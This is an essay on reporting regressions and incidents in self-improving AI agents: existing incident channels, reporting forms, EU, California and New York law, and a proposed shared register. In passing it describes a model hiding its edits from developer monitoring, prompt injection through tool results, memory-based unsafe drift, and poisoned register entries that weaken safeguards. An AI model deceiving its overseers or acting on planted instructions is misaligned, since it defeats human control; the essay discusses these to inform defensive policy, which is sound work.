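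In the catalogue, 184 records involve real harm and 280 are flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated without harming anyone. Only 23 are failed attacks or harmless failures, the closest equivalent to near misses. Of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker, 87 caused harm. Agents surely fail harmlessly more often than that, so probably hardly anyone publishes a failure that did no damage.

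### What existing channels record

The AI Incident Database groups public reports by the event they describe and accepts submissions from anyone. Its definition of an incident covers alleged harm and "near harm" to people, property or the environment. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in news articles and also tracks hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the OECD's definition of hazards as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. An update that weakened an agent's refusals might well qualify as a hazard, but the monitor won't find it unless it is reported in the news.

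MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launched a more private channel in 2024. Companies can report AI incidents to MITRE, which shares anonymised versions with a trusted group of contributors. This suits companies unwilling to publish a failure under their own name, although the channel grew out of work on security rather than lost abilities.

A flaw can be reported even if it hasn't caused harm. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for outsiders who test systems in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may concern. Their definition of a flaw extends beyond security, so it could cover some safety regressions. But outsiders usually have access only to the current version, so when they find a failure, they can't show that an earlier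 version succeeded or that an update caused the failure. The US House Science Committee has passed an AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare several reporting forms, including one proposed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and add their own. The forms differ in what they record about the AI system:

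| Form | Information about the system |
|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Context of use, autonomy, interaction with other systems |
| European Commission's template | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions |
| CSET's proposal | Technical documents that describe the model, system and data |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Model name, version, release date and configuration |
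| Kumar and colleagues' catalogue | Autonomy, capabilities, vendor, type of trigger |

None of these, as described, has a separate field for the parent version or the update responsible for the regression. A reporter could add both in a free-text box, but other teams couldn't search for them reliably.

The omission matters more for a self-improving system than for ordinary software. Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run used a frozen language model, so a form with only the model's name and version would not distinguish the agent that scored 20% from the one that scored 50%. Sidhu and colleagues separately recommend that companies keep a time-stamped log of model updates, fine-tuning and changes to tools and safeguards. Adding fields for the parent version and the latest changes would put the relevant part of that log in the report.

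### Lessons from aviation and software

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. This works because reports go to an agency that doesn't punish anyone, and because people benefit from reporting. A report without a name is also hard to trace because there are many thousands of pilots.

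International rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

Some of these conditions could hold for self-improving AI. Engineers see failures that their employers don't publish, and a neutral organisation could receive their reports. But no regulator offers a waiver for reporting a harmless regression. Anonymity would also be weak for frontier systems. If only five companies run systems of a certain size, a detailed report may identify the company even with its name removed.

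Software security relies on public identifiers. MITRE maintains the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes how these numbers let people refer consistently to the same problem across very different systems. An administrator can look up the number, find out which versions have the fault, and install the fix.

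Sharing records of regressions depends on many people running the same version, and users of self-improving systems often do not. Two companies may start with the same agent on Monday and have different agents by Friday. A public warning about version 42 would be useless to a team whose version 42 contains other changes. But the underlying model, harness and updater are often shared, so identifiers for those would still help. Regressions are also harder to reproduce than many software faults, because the system may fail only half the time and a hosted model may no longer be available.

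The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's related list of weakness types, is a better model for the rest. The coding agent example shows that cutting off long output can hide the decisive error. Any team can check for this problem, whatever it calls its versions. A shared register should therefore describe the type of harmful update and number the individual case.

### What the law requires

Current laws define reportable events mainly by the harm they cause. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

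- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report serious incidents. Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In the United States, California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a reportable incident.

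| Law | Deadline for the report | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Originally 2 August 2026 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
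| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the start dates for the EU's duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect before then.

In California, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

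- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

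The deception clause is the most relevant to self-improving systems because it doesn't require harm. If an update led a frontier model to hide its edits from its developer's monitoring, the California law might require the developer to report it before anyone got hurt. But the law would not require a report if an update made the same model much worse at medical questions, unless the errors met one of the four conditions.

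When European rules cover an incident, the required report could show which update caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models that requires reports to include the chain of events behind an incident and an analysis of its root cause. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

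Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It is unclear whether this covers updates that a system makes to itself, since those aren't part of an investigation. A cautious provider would stop the updates and save the current version anyway, because further updates could remove the evidence.

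### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

In the United States, developers can agree to let the government test their models before release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill from George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would add conditions to these agreements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could sign one only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to develop the model. Evaluators could ask for:

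- figures on AI use that the company already keeps;
- an estimate of how much of this work took place without human review;
- the method behind that estimate.

The tests would also have to examine whether the model can do AI research on its own, and NIST would assess trends in that ability.

The bill would give evaluators better evidence about automation than published benchmarks do, but not necessarily records of regressions. A company could truthfully report that AI wrote 80% of its code and still not list any failed updates. The bill's list of examples is open-ended, so evaluators might ask for more, but any request must concern how much the company used AI. The bill also doesn't create a public register.

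Participation would remain voluntary, according to a statement from Harrigan's office reported by MeriTalk. A developer that disliked the conditions could decline the agreement, and the government would then learn less than it does now. The bill is not law. It was introduced on 27 August 2026, and its latest listed action is referral to the House science committee (OurCongress, *H.R. 10180*, 2026).

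Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Such activity includes evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. The requirement would not cover ordinary losses of ability.

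### The case for a shared register

The best argument for a shared register is that a single team may never see a rare failure, or may see it once and dismiss it as bad luck. Suppose one update in 200 causes a particular regression, independently of the others. A team that tries 50 updates has only a

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

chance of seeing it. If 20 such teams pool their records, the chance that at least one of them sees it rises to about 99%, and the expected number of cases is five. With five cases, it becomes possible to look for a common cause. The benefit would be smaller if the teams' systems had little in common.

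Teams can also use a register to find tests they lack. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the results of their tools. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker, so it doesn't test failures that occur without one. A list of regressions could reveal similar gaps in acceptance tests. For example, a team that had never tested long compiler messages could add some to its tests after reading about the coding agent.

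There is little direct evidence that sharing records between teams prevents regressions. Sidhu and colleagues caution that collecting incidents doesn't reduce risk unless someone analyses them. The closest evidence comes from the HGM-Dual experiment, in which updaters that could read the history of earlier edits appeared to make fewer harmful ones. But the earlier edits came from the same search, and lessons from another company's system would probably be less relevant.

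A register should record how many updates each team tried as well as the failures. Without that number, ten reports from one team and two from another could mean that the first has a worse updater, tests more carefully or makes more updates. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue has this problem. Of the 336 cases in which an agent based on generative AI acted, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises this to 40%, so the figure depends heavily on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to treat it as a failure rate.

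### Objections to a register

Companies will object that detailed records expose trade secrets. The exact change may contain valuable code, and the reason for accepting it may reveal what the company is working on. The objection is serious, given how much Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment. A company could publish a short description of the change and the loss, and release the full record after six months. In the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the full record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. With this delay, a warning about a particular model may be out of date by the time others can check it, but warnings about general mistakes, such as cutting off error messages, will stay useful longer.

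Legal exposure may be harder to deal with. A customer who lost money could use a regression record to show that the company knew about a fault. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing under the EU rules, but it doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. A private register can keep reports confidential, but only lawmakers can restrict their use in court. Any such protection should cover the act of reporting and not the underlying conduct, or a company could escape liability for a dangerous update by reporting it.

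Some records would help attackers. As described earlier, one web-browsing agent became more likely to take unsafe actions after storing memories of harmless tasks. An attacker could learn from a detailed record of that failure to give the agent plenty of harmless work before making a dangerous request. The register's operators could withhold such records until the developer has repaired the fault, and show the details only to vetted researchers. Kumar and colleagues take a similar precaution by publishing short excerpts and no new attack code.

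Self-improving systems create further risks because their updaters may read the register. Someone could submit a false record whose recommended repair weakens a safeguard, and dozens of systems might adopt it. Genuine records could also reveal held-out tasks to the updater. Updaters should therefore treat every entry as an untrusted suggestion that has to pass the usual acceptance test, and teams should keep held-out tasks out of the register.

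Trivial reports could also make the important ones hard to find. Suppose 100 teams each try 1,000 updates a year and reject 90% of them. If a reviewer for the register spends 15 minutes on every rejected update, the work takes 22,500 hours a year, or about 13 full-time reviewers. Teams could instead send full records only for updates that they kept and that later proved harmful, and submit the rejected updates as simple counts. If 5% of the 10,000 kept updates proved harmful, reviewing those 500 records would take 125 hours.

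A minimum severity for reports could exclude small losses that add up. Sidhu and colleagues report this concern about AI incidents that look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate. The threshold could instead apply only to reports that need human review, while programs submit short entries for smaller losses. Automatic entries alone would not be enough, because monitoring misses some failures. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest.

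The operator's independence also matters, because a company listed in a register should be able to challenge an entry without appealing to a competitor or potential supplier. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they completed the catalogue.

Open-source harnesses are probably the best place to start the register. Their code is already public, so trade secrets matter less, and many teams run the same components, so one team's warning is more likely to apply to another. Their developers could test whether the register works by giving half the participating teams access to it and comparing how often each half repeats a known mistake.
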